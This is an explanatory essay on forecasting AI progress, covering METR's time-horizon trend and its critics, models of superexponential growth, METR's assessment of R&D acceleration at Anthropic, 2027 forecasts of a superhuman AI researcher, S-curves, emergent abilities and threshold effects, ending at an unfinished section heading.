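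In November 2026 the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested how much such errors matter in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores the attempts in which people failed. When the analysis carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failures raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals cannot finish is harder than it looks from the successful attempts alone. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

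An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the estimated doubling time, because it moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. At the recent pace, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 would shift the date when the horizon is projected to reach a working year by about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time would shift it by about two months.

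An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and the measured trend slower than the real one. Estimated times could have the opposite effect if the estimators exaggerate more as tasks get longer.

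Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

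Models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4, with a time horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024 was therefore easier than it looked on METR's chart. This cannot explain the growth since then, which all took place above 30 minutes.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable models of growth fit the January data about equally well but make very different forecasts. ErnestScribbler's result is compatible with this. The doubling time so far is well established, but the data do not show whether it will hold for the next six doublings.

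### Are the tasks too tidy?

Transformer's article objects more broadly that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this objection and rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task or whether a resource is limited. Among tasks of a given length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. If this holds in general, messiness delays the date by a fixed amount without changing the slope of the trend.

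However, METR scored even the messier tasks with automatic tests. In later work, it found that performance dropped substantially when it judged results as a whole. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organized to use.

METR's defenders also point to similar trends in other fields. The critic answered in Transformer that these are not independent confirmation, because many of the human times in those benchmarks are guesses, the tasks have the same problems with realism, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. This is a fair objection to treating the agreement as proof, but shared flaws would have to grow steadily worse over several years to produce an exponential trend where none existed.

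### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

A better test of realism is how models do on work that people need done. The day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with performance on such work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from an OpenAI report on its own research and from Google's published documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates that at 80% success, the horizons METR's trend implies are 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced models as of September 1, the ratios are 133 and 177.

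The larger pair of ratios starts from a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 minutes and nine minutes. METR did not measure that 26.7 hours. It comes from Naam's charts, which convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, into task lengths. METR's own best figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, which is equivalent to about five and a half hours at 80% success, using the ratio in the 2025 paper. Converting from the index therefore seems to have made the gap about five times too large. One reply that Naam lists, that the index may not be the ideal measure, looks right here. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more credible because they compare like models with like.

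OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives results nearer to 50%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from it that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap is much larger at 80%.

Another reply is that some real-world tasks are impossible, which could explain why the gap widens at 80%. METR checked that a person could complete each of its original tasks. A request in a real company may be impossible because somebody forgot to grant access to a file or because the idea was wrong. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the logistic curve above, this cuts its 80% horizon by four-fifths but its 50% horizon by only a third.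 If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls more than thirtyfold, which is nearly the whole of Naam's gap, and at 20% the model has no 80% horizon. Nobody has published the true share, so this shows only that an 80% horizon on unfiltered work is very sensitive to it. METR's own 80% horizons are also weakly supported, since METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit them separately from the 50% ones.

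The tenfold gap at 50% may have a simpler cause. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers. If OpenAI measures it by how long it takes researchers who know the project, a roughly tenfold difference is expected, and the two measurements can both be right. In that case, the shorter horizon is the better one for projecting when AI can replace experienced staff.

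Naam also considers the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, so outsiders cannot check this.

Agents' success inside OpenAI depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. In September the company had announced an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the earlier report of that name, specifies that the system works under human direction. Its definition of an intern includes no success rate, so a system can meet it and still fail on half of a mixed set of three-hour tasks.

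Naam's most important claim is that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. A horizon of two and a half hours must double 9.6 times to reach a working year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes just under three years, only about a year longer than the projection from METR's figure. If the internal horizon doubles once a year, it takes almost ten years.

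Four months of data is too little to decide between these. On METR's trend, the 80% horizon would double slightly more than once in that time. On METR's curve, one doubling raises success on tasks as long as the original horizon from 80% to about 88%. A small change in the mix of tasks could hide that improvement. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving their agents increasingly complex work, which would hide it if the estimated hours did not reflect the added difficulty.

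## What happens if growth speeds up or levels off

The projected dates so far assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is superexponential and AI reaches the target earlier than projected. If growth has a ceiling, it may follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens, so AI may reach the target later than projected or never.

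The three quantities in the table start at about 1 and double in the first year. The logistic quantity has a ceiling of 1,024, ten doublings above the start. Each doubling of the superexponential quantity takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 49 |
| 8 | 205 | 256 | 995 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 11,700 |
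| 15 | 993 | 32,768 | 137 million |
| 20 | 1,023 | 1 million | Infinite |

After three years the highest value is only 13% above the lowest. Measurements of AI are far too rough to detect a difference that small. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covered more than a factor of four.

A short formula links the logistic curve to the exponential one, where E is the level the exponential has reached at the same moment:

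logistic level = E ÷ (1 + E ÷ ceiling)

When E is a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is 9% below E. When E equals the ceiling, the formula gives E ÷ 2, so the logistic curve is one doubling behind. The quantity is then at half its ceiling, so a forecaster who waits for a shortfall of a full doubling before believing in a ceiling will recognize it only when less than one doubling of growth remains.

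The same formula gives the delay that a ceiling causes:

delay in doublings = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − target ÷ ceiling))

If the ceiling is ten times the target, the delay is about a seventh of a doubling. If it is twice the target, the delay is one doubling, and if it is 1% above the target, the delay is 6.7 doublings. At METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, even the last of these is only two years. Somebody who expects a logistic curve to postpone human-level AI by decades therefore has to argue that the ceiling is below the target, or almost exactly at it. (Growth can also slow down without any ceiling, if each doubling takes longer than the last.)

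### Machines that design better machines

The usual reason for expecting superexponential growth is that AI will help to build AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

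This argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but the improvements might get smaller, or each might take longer to find than the last.

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, put numbers on the feedback. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated that the price of computing halved every four years, thanks to a few thousand computer scientists. Once there were machines equal to that whole community, twice as many researchers would be at work, and the price would halve in two years. Two equations describe the process:

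dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured so that R = 1 buys a second community in one year at the starting price. A is 0.1733, which makes the price halve every four years if the community stays the same size. Combining the equations gives:

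dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

In exponential growth, a quantity increases at a rate proportional to its size. In this equation, the rate depends on the square of the quantity, and c becomes infinite after a finite time. That takes 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore delays that point by only 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper in forty years. Ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million in 2025, and with a budget of $10 million a year, the infinity would arrive in about 2036. All of this depended on somebody finding a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take one to fifty years.

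A simple sum shows the same effect. Suppose the first doubling of machine ability takes four years, and each doubling makes research twice as fast:

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 years

After each doubling, the time left until year eight equals the length of the doubling that just ended. The total time therefore gets arbitrarily close to eight years without passing it, and infinitely many doublings fit into those eight years.

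Nothing physical can do this. The twentieth doubling would take four minutes and the thirtieth a quarter of a second, and nobody can make a chip or test an idea that fast, so the model must fail before year eight. Solomonoff himself noted that infinities in science usually signal "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". The model can still be right for long enough to matter. Solomonoff thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the eleven years before his own infinity point.

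Solomonoff also assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If later improvements are harder to find, the result can be completely different. In the table, each doubling still makes research twice as fast, and only the amount of research needed for the next doubling varies.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
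|---|---|---|
| The same | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | Infinite after 8 years |
| 1.8 times as much | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 | Infinite after 40 years |
| Twice as much | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 4, 6, 9, 13.5 | Slower and slower growth, with no ceiling |

So feedback produces an explosion only if it speeds up research faster than research gets harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an explosion in a similar way, as progress that keeps raising its own growth rate while the other inputs stay fixed. Researchers have already made some of the easy gains. They can remove duplicated text from training data, or correct the balance between model size and the amount of data, only once.

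### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Feedback should show up first inside AI companies, whose staff use the newest models before anyone else. METR's researchers looked for it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and the conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

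The main public evidence that growth has sped up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

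When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper and weaken the finding. Another possible explanation, which would not weaken the finding, is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon. Other causes probably also contributed to the part of the speed-up that occurred in late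 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to rely on a benchmark trend with a wide margin of error and on the judgment of people who saw more of the evidence.

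There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and METR's staff had expected a different result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than METR thought right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

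### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. (Epoch's figures, 3-fold a year for algorithms and 3.6-fold for computation, give 3.2 times.) Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's final guess is that researchers would have to work about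 ten times as fast.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying that AI let them work 12 times as fast. Such self-reports can be badly wrong, and counts of output are not much more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

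The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out training computation but not experimental computation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and doubling experimental computation relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24 times without any help from AI.

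Tadepalli also tests the self-reports by working out what they imply. He uses Greenblatt's model of research, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computation^0.45. If AI makes labor seven times as fast, losing the AI would slow research as much as cutting experimental computation by a factor of 7^(0.55/0.45), or nearly 11. Anthropic should then prefer losing 91% of its experimental chips to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

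OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. In the same model, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This is far below 12, even allowing for the fact that the question leaves out how much GPT-5.2 already helped with research.

A later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), calculates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half if the computation used for experiments grew in proportion to the researchers' productivity. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had reason to increase computation this way, but has no figures showing whether it did. METR could not publish the evidence behind its own 80% figure either.

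Any projection depends on what causes growth to speed up. Better AI can sustain a speed-up by leading to still better AI, whereas a speed-up that comes from buying chips lasts only as long as a company can keep buying them faster than before.

### Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. This is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74.

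They mainly forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They define this roughly as an AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the best human researchers and no AI. They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
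| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect on research of each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of feedback by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

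All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

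The agreement among the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them extend recent data from a single company, and several depend on the same staff reports or on METR's estimate. The methods that only extend a trend could be too slow if the trend is real, because they leave out further feedback, or too fast if the past year was unusual.

The last row of the table has a different problem. The full model simulates many possible futures, each with its own values for the unknown quantities. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Matching METR's finding therefore means discarding nearly all the simulated futures and relying on a few extreme ones.

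A result that was so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose that in August there was a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given METR's finding a 30% chance. The finding then raises the chance that the model is badly wrong from 10% to about 45%. The forecasters looked for an explanation in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the dates move later if the runs must match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well.

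Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. METR's time horizon illustrates this. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, AI would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-year career in about three and a half years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take a little over two years. If each took 10% more, it would take six years, and one year of data would not be enough to distinguish these three cases.

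Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI becomes a superhuman researcher. People who expect human-level AI much later often accept that AI research will be automated, but they doubt that this will quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because data about other kinds of work may be slow to collect. METR's assessment doesn't help settle this dispute, because METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, where companies can generate data and check results on their own computers.

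### What could slow growth down

Chips, electricity and money limit how long computation can keep growing at its present rate. At Grace's rate of price decline, spending on the largest training runs must double every year for their computation to keep growing 3.6-fold annually. If the largest run cost $1 billion now, the largest run ten years later would cost about $1 trillion. Data centers also need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build however fast the design work goes.

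A limit on computation would slow progress but might not stop it. Better algorithms can make AI more capable on the same chips, and the feedback in Lifland and colleagues' forecast comes mostly from software. But testing algorithms also takes computation, so the limit would slow software progress too.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a tenth of a research project is spent waiting for training runs to finish, making everything else ten times as fast speeds up the project only 5.3 times, and no amount of intelligence applied to the rest can make the project more than ten times as fast. Suppose that no doubling in the eight-year sum can take less than six months. The first four doublings take seven and a half years, and after that progress doubles every six months indefinitely. Such a limit turns superexponential growth back into exponential growth, at a much faster pace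 than before.

Data may also run short. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, a 2025 paper, identifies data and computing facilities as the two limits on the current wave of AI. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers partly avoids the data limit because it needs no new human text.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Sceptics usually have in mind limits such as the need for new power stations and trillion-dollar budgets, and a year is too short to show much about those. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it is unknown at what point such limits would begin to slow automated AI research.

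Early in 2026, time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months, partly because of reinforcement learning. When this training used 1% of a company's training computation, a tenfold increase raised the total by only 9%, but once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A forecaster therefore predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to doubling every seven months by 2027, a prediction people can already check.

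The predicted slowdown has not clearly appeared. METR's November figure for the doubling time was 3.6 months, and the longest measured horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months since January's revision, though the set of tasks has changed. The slowdown could still come in 2027. If it doesn't, possible reasons include feedback from AI and a new source of gains from training.

### Fitting S-curves to AI progress

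Several papers have looked for a levelling-off in the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a logistic curve (also called a sigmoid) to METR's measurements and finds that it matches them better than an exponential does. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with METR's own curve is not rigorous, because a model with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit the same points more closely.

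*Position*, a companion paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that growth has already passed its inflection point, where it starts to slow. On a plain logistic curve, this point is at half the ceiling. If the longest task AI could complete at 50% reliability was then a little over five hours, as in METR's January revision, the curve would never have risen much above eleven hours. Public models reached 27 hours by November.

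Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a forecast that AI progress would level off, which the next model released proved wrong. It compares this to the annual World Energy Outlook, which repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off while installations kept growing at the same rate. Every exponential must flatten eventually, but this is as true in the second year of growth as in the fiftieth, so it can't be used to predict when.

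The more elaborate model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* may be more useful. It splits AI's ability into base capabilities and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Reasoning models started a new curve while the older one was flattening. The paper says that its model assumes a plateau unless somebody makes a significant breakthrough, so the plateau it forecasts is not a finding. A new technique as important as reasoning would add a third curve.

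Solomonoff noticed in 1985 that the price of computing kept falling exponentially as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. A series of S-curves can therefore look like one exponential as long as new ones keep starting.

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fits a series of logistic curves to the whole history of AI and dates the third wave from 2009 to 2040. It checks the result against the cumulative number of AI papers from 2008 to 2023, which a logistic curve also fits well. But that number measures how much researchers publish, and it could level off or keep rising whether or not AI improves. We also can't infer from the third wave ending in 2040 whether a fourth will follow.

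A stricter test is to hide some of the data and see which curve predicts it best. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale, the second steeper than the first, predicted the hidden data best. That pattern is a single change from one exponential to a faster one, around the time reasoning models arrived, with no sign of a ceiling or continuing acceleration. The test came before most of the period that METR studied at Anthropic, so it cannot show whether the pace has changed again.

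## How smooth progress can produce sudden capability

AI can gain an ability suddenly even when the progress behind it is steady. A task may have many steps that all have to go right, researchers may score it in a way that hides early progress, or a machine may have little use until it is better or cheaper than a person. None of these causes requires the linear scale that makes Drum's lake seem to fill all at once, or the feedback that would speed up progress itself.

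### Long chains of steps

Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that a single mistake ruins the result, and that a system has the same chance of getting each step right, whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing is then:

success on the task = (success on one step)^(number of steps)

A system that gets 90% of steps right seems fairly competent, but it finishes the 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts.

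| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | About 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 693 |

If the failure rate on each step halves every year, success on a 100-step task rises from 2% to 61% in the three years it takes the failure rate to fall from 4% to 0.5%. Someone testing only that task would have seen almost no success in the years before. Testing ten-step tasks as well would have given earlier warning, because those become feasible when the failure rate is ten times higher.

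The last column grows tenfold whenever the failure rate falls tenfold. So if the failure rate falls steadily, the length of task a system can complete grows exponentially, which is one possible explanation for the trend in METR's time horizon.

METR's data don't fit the simplest version of this model, though. If the number of steps is proportional to the time a person needs, an AI system with a 50-minute horizon should complete only about one in 800 tasks that take a working day, but METR's curve gives one in eight. AI systems do much better on long tasks than the chain predicts, probably in part because they can notice a mistake and go back. Their failures also cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did, and a mix of easy and hard tasks makes the average success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

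A system's capability can jump when it checks its own work. If it gets 90% of steps right and then finds and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, it ends up with 99% right. Its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 0.003% to 37%, although it is no better at doing any step the first time.

If a person corrects each mistake, a system that is 90% reliable at each step needs help about ten times in a 100-step task. At 99% it needs help about once, and at 99.9% about once in ten tasks. The system therefore becomes steadily more useful to someone working alongside it, even though its ability to finish the task alone appears suddenly.

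### Emergent abilities and the way researchers score them

Researchers have found many apparent examples of sudden ability in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. On a typical chart, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, beyond which they do much better.

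A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring method had created many of these jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the argument by comparing two scores. Exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, often jumps. The probability a model assigns to each piece of the correct answer tends to improve smoothly with scale.

Suppose an answer has ten characters and is marked correct only if all ten are right. As a model's accuracy on each character rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The arithmetic is the same as for a chain of steps, but here a researcher can remove the jump by marking each character separately.

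A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose underlying score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its scale, while the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses that threshold. With many questions, the jump is sharper if they are close together in difficulty. Suppose the score rises ten points with every tenfold increase in scale, and the questions' pass marks follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the pass marks is two points, the share of passes goes from 1% to 99% within about one tenfold increase. If it is ten points, the same change takes between four and five tenfold increases.

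A jump that depends on the scoring can still matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is a mirage depends on what the score means for mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form. An accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so exact match measures whether the answer is usable. The smoother score is more useful to a forecaster, who wants to know how far a model that fails today is from succeeding.

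In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested whether smoother scores always remove the jump. They gave two sets of multiple-choice questions to copies of models saved partway through training. They scored the results by accuracy, by the probability the model gave to the right answer, and by the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the model's probabilities. All three began to improve when the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. The last two measures are continuous, so marking each answer simply right or wrong cannot explain the result.

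Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in training. On an addition task with longer numbers, the models fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, and this happened even with a continuous score. If larger models are more likely to end up in the better cluster, the average over many training runs improves smoothly with size, while results from a single run at each size seem to jump. A company that can afford only one run of its largest model would see the jump.

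*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a model produces. This suggests a reorganization inside the model, though word lengths in small models are very different from the abilities people worry about. Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves accepted that some real jumps might exist.

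Scoring therefore explains some of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes emergent abilities as hard to predict from smaller models. Du and colleagues' result makes the difficulty more specific, because a forecaster may be able to extrapolate training loss quite well but also has to know which level of loss brings which ability. Hardware forecasters have the same problem when they choose an estimate of the brain's computing power as their target.

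### Passing through the human range

Even when everybody can see a score rising smoothly, people may experience the result as sudden because human abilities occupy only a small part of the scale. Andy Jones, one of the first researchers Anthropic hired, uses computer chess as an example in *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025. By his account, chess programs improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. (Elo is the chess rating system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins.) In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

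These figures are too neat. Going from a 90% score to a 10% score takes a change of about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. The 90% for 2000 also can't describe play against the best machines, since Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997. But a grandmaster who stays at the same level still goes from usually winning to usually losing within a small part of the history of computer chess, and steady improvement in the programs is enough to explain this. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 that was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

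How suddenly a machine seems to overtake people depends on which people it is compared with. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2,500, and no human has reached 2,900, so a program gaining 50 points a year would pass all grandmasters within eight years of reaching the weakest. But it would have passed a club player rated 1,500 twenty years before that period began, so overtaking chess players as a whole would take decades.

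AI has improved much faster in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not exactly comparable because Epoch revised the problems in between. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's score on version 2, rounded to 98%.

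The odds of solving a Tier 4 problem went from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favour in 14 months. If they grew by the same factor every month, the best score took nine months to rise from 10% to 90%. When the odds grow exponentially, a percentage score will seem to jump in the middle, especially if the problems are similarly difficult. The score measures little of the progress made before the first problems are solved or after the last ones are.

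Epoch's next benchmark brought scores back to near zero. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, from 652 on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to settle each one with a computer-checked proof, without human guidance and on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, which had already finished another benchmark, scored 3% (two problems), and the other four models scored zero. The low score is no reason to expect slow progress, since scores on Tier 4 started at about the same level.

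### When a machine becomes cheaper than a horse

For the horses in Jones's title, cost mattered as well as ability. Jones says that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries after 1700, and that for the first 120 years horses "didn't notice at all". The United States had 25 million horses in 1920, and between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the country's horses disappeared. Jones concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

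The actual history was less smooth. An improvement of 20% a decade makes engines about 38 times better in 200 years, but small petrol engines replaced the horse, rather than just better steam engines. They powered cars, trucks and tractors that farmers could afford. Someone extending a chart of steam engines would have had to guess that a different kind of engine would take over.

A price threshold makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose a machine that does a certain job costs 16 times as much as a worker, and its price halves every year. For almost four years, no employer who cares about cost buys one. After four years the machine costs the same as the worker, and a year later it costs half as much. The price halved in both the first year and the fifth, but only the later drop changed what employers did.

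Jones saw something similar at work. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. In December Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later 80% of the questions that used to reach him no longer did. Claude was answering 30,000 a month, at what Jones estimates was a thousandth of his cost. Price had stopped being the obstacle long before Claude was good enough. When a machine is a thousand times cheaper than a person, it goes from useless to widely used as soon as it is good enough, and people may use it far more than they used the person. This is one part of one job at an AI company, and new employees' questions are unusually easy to hand over, so it doesn't show how fast whole jobs would be automated.

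### How often technologies have jumped

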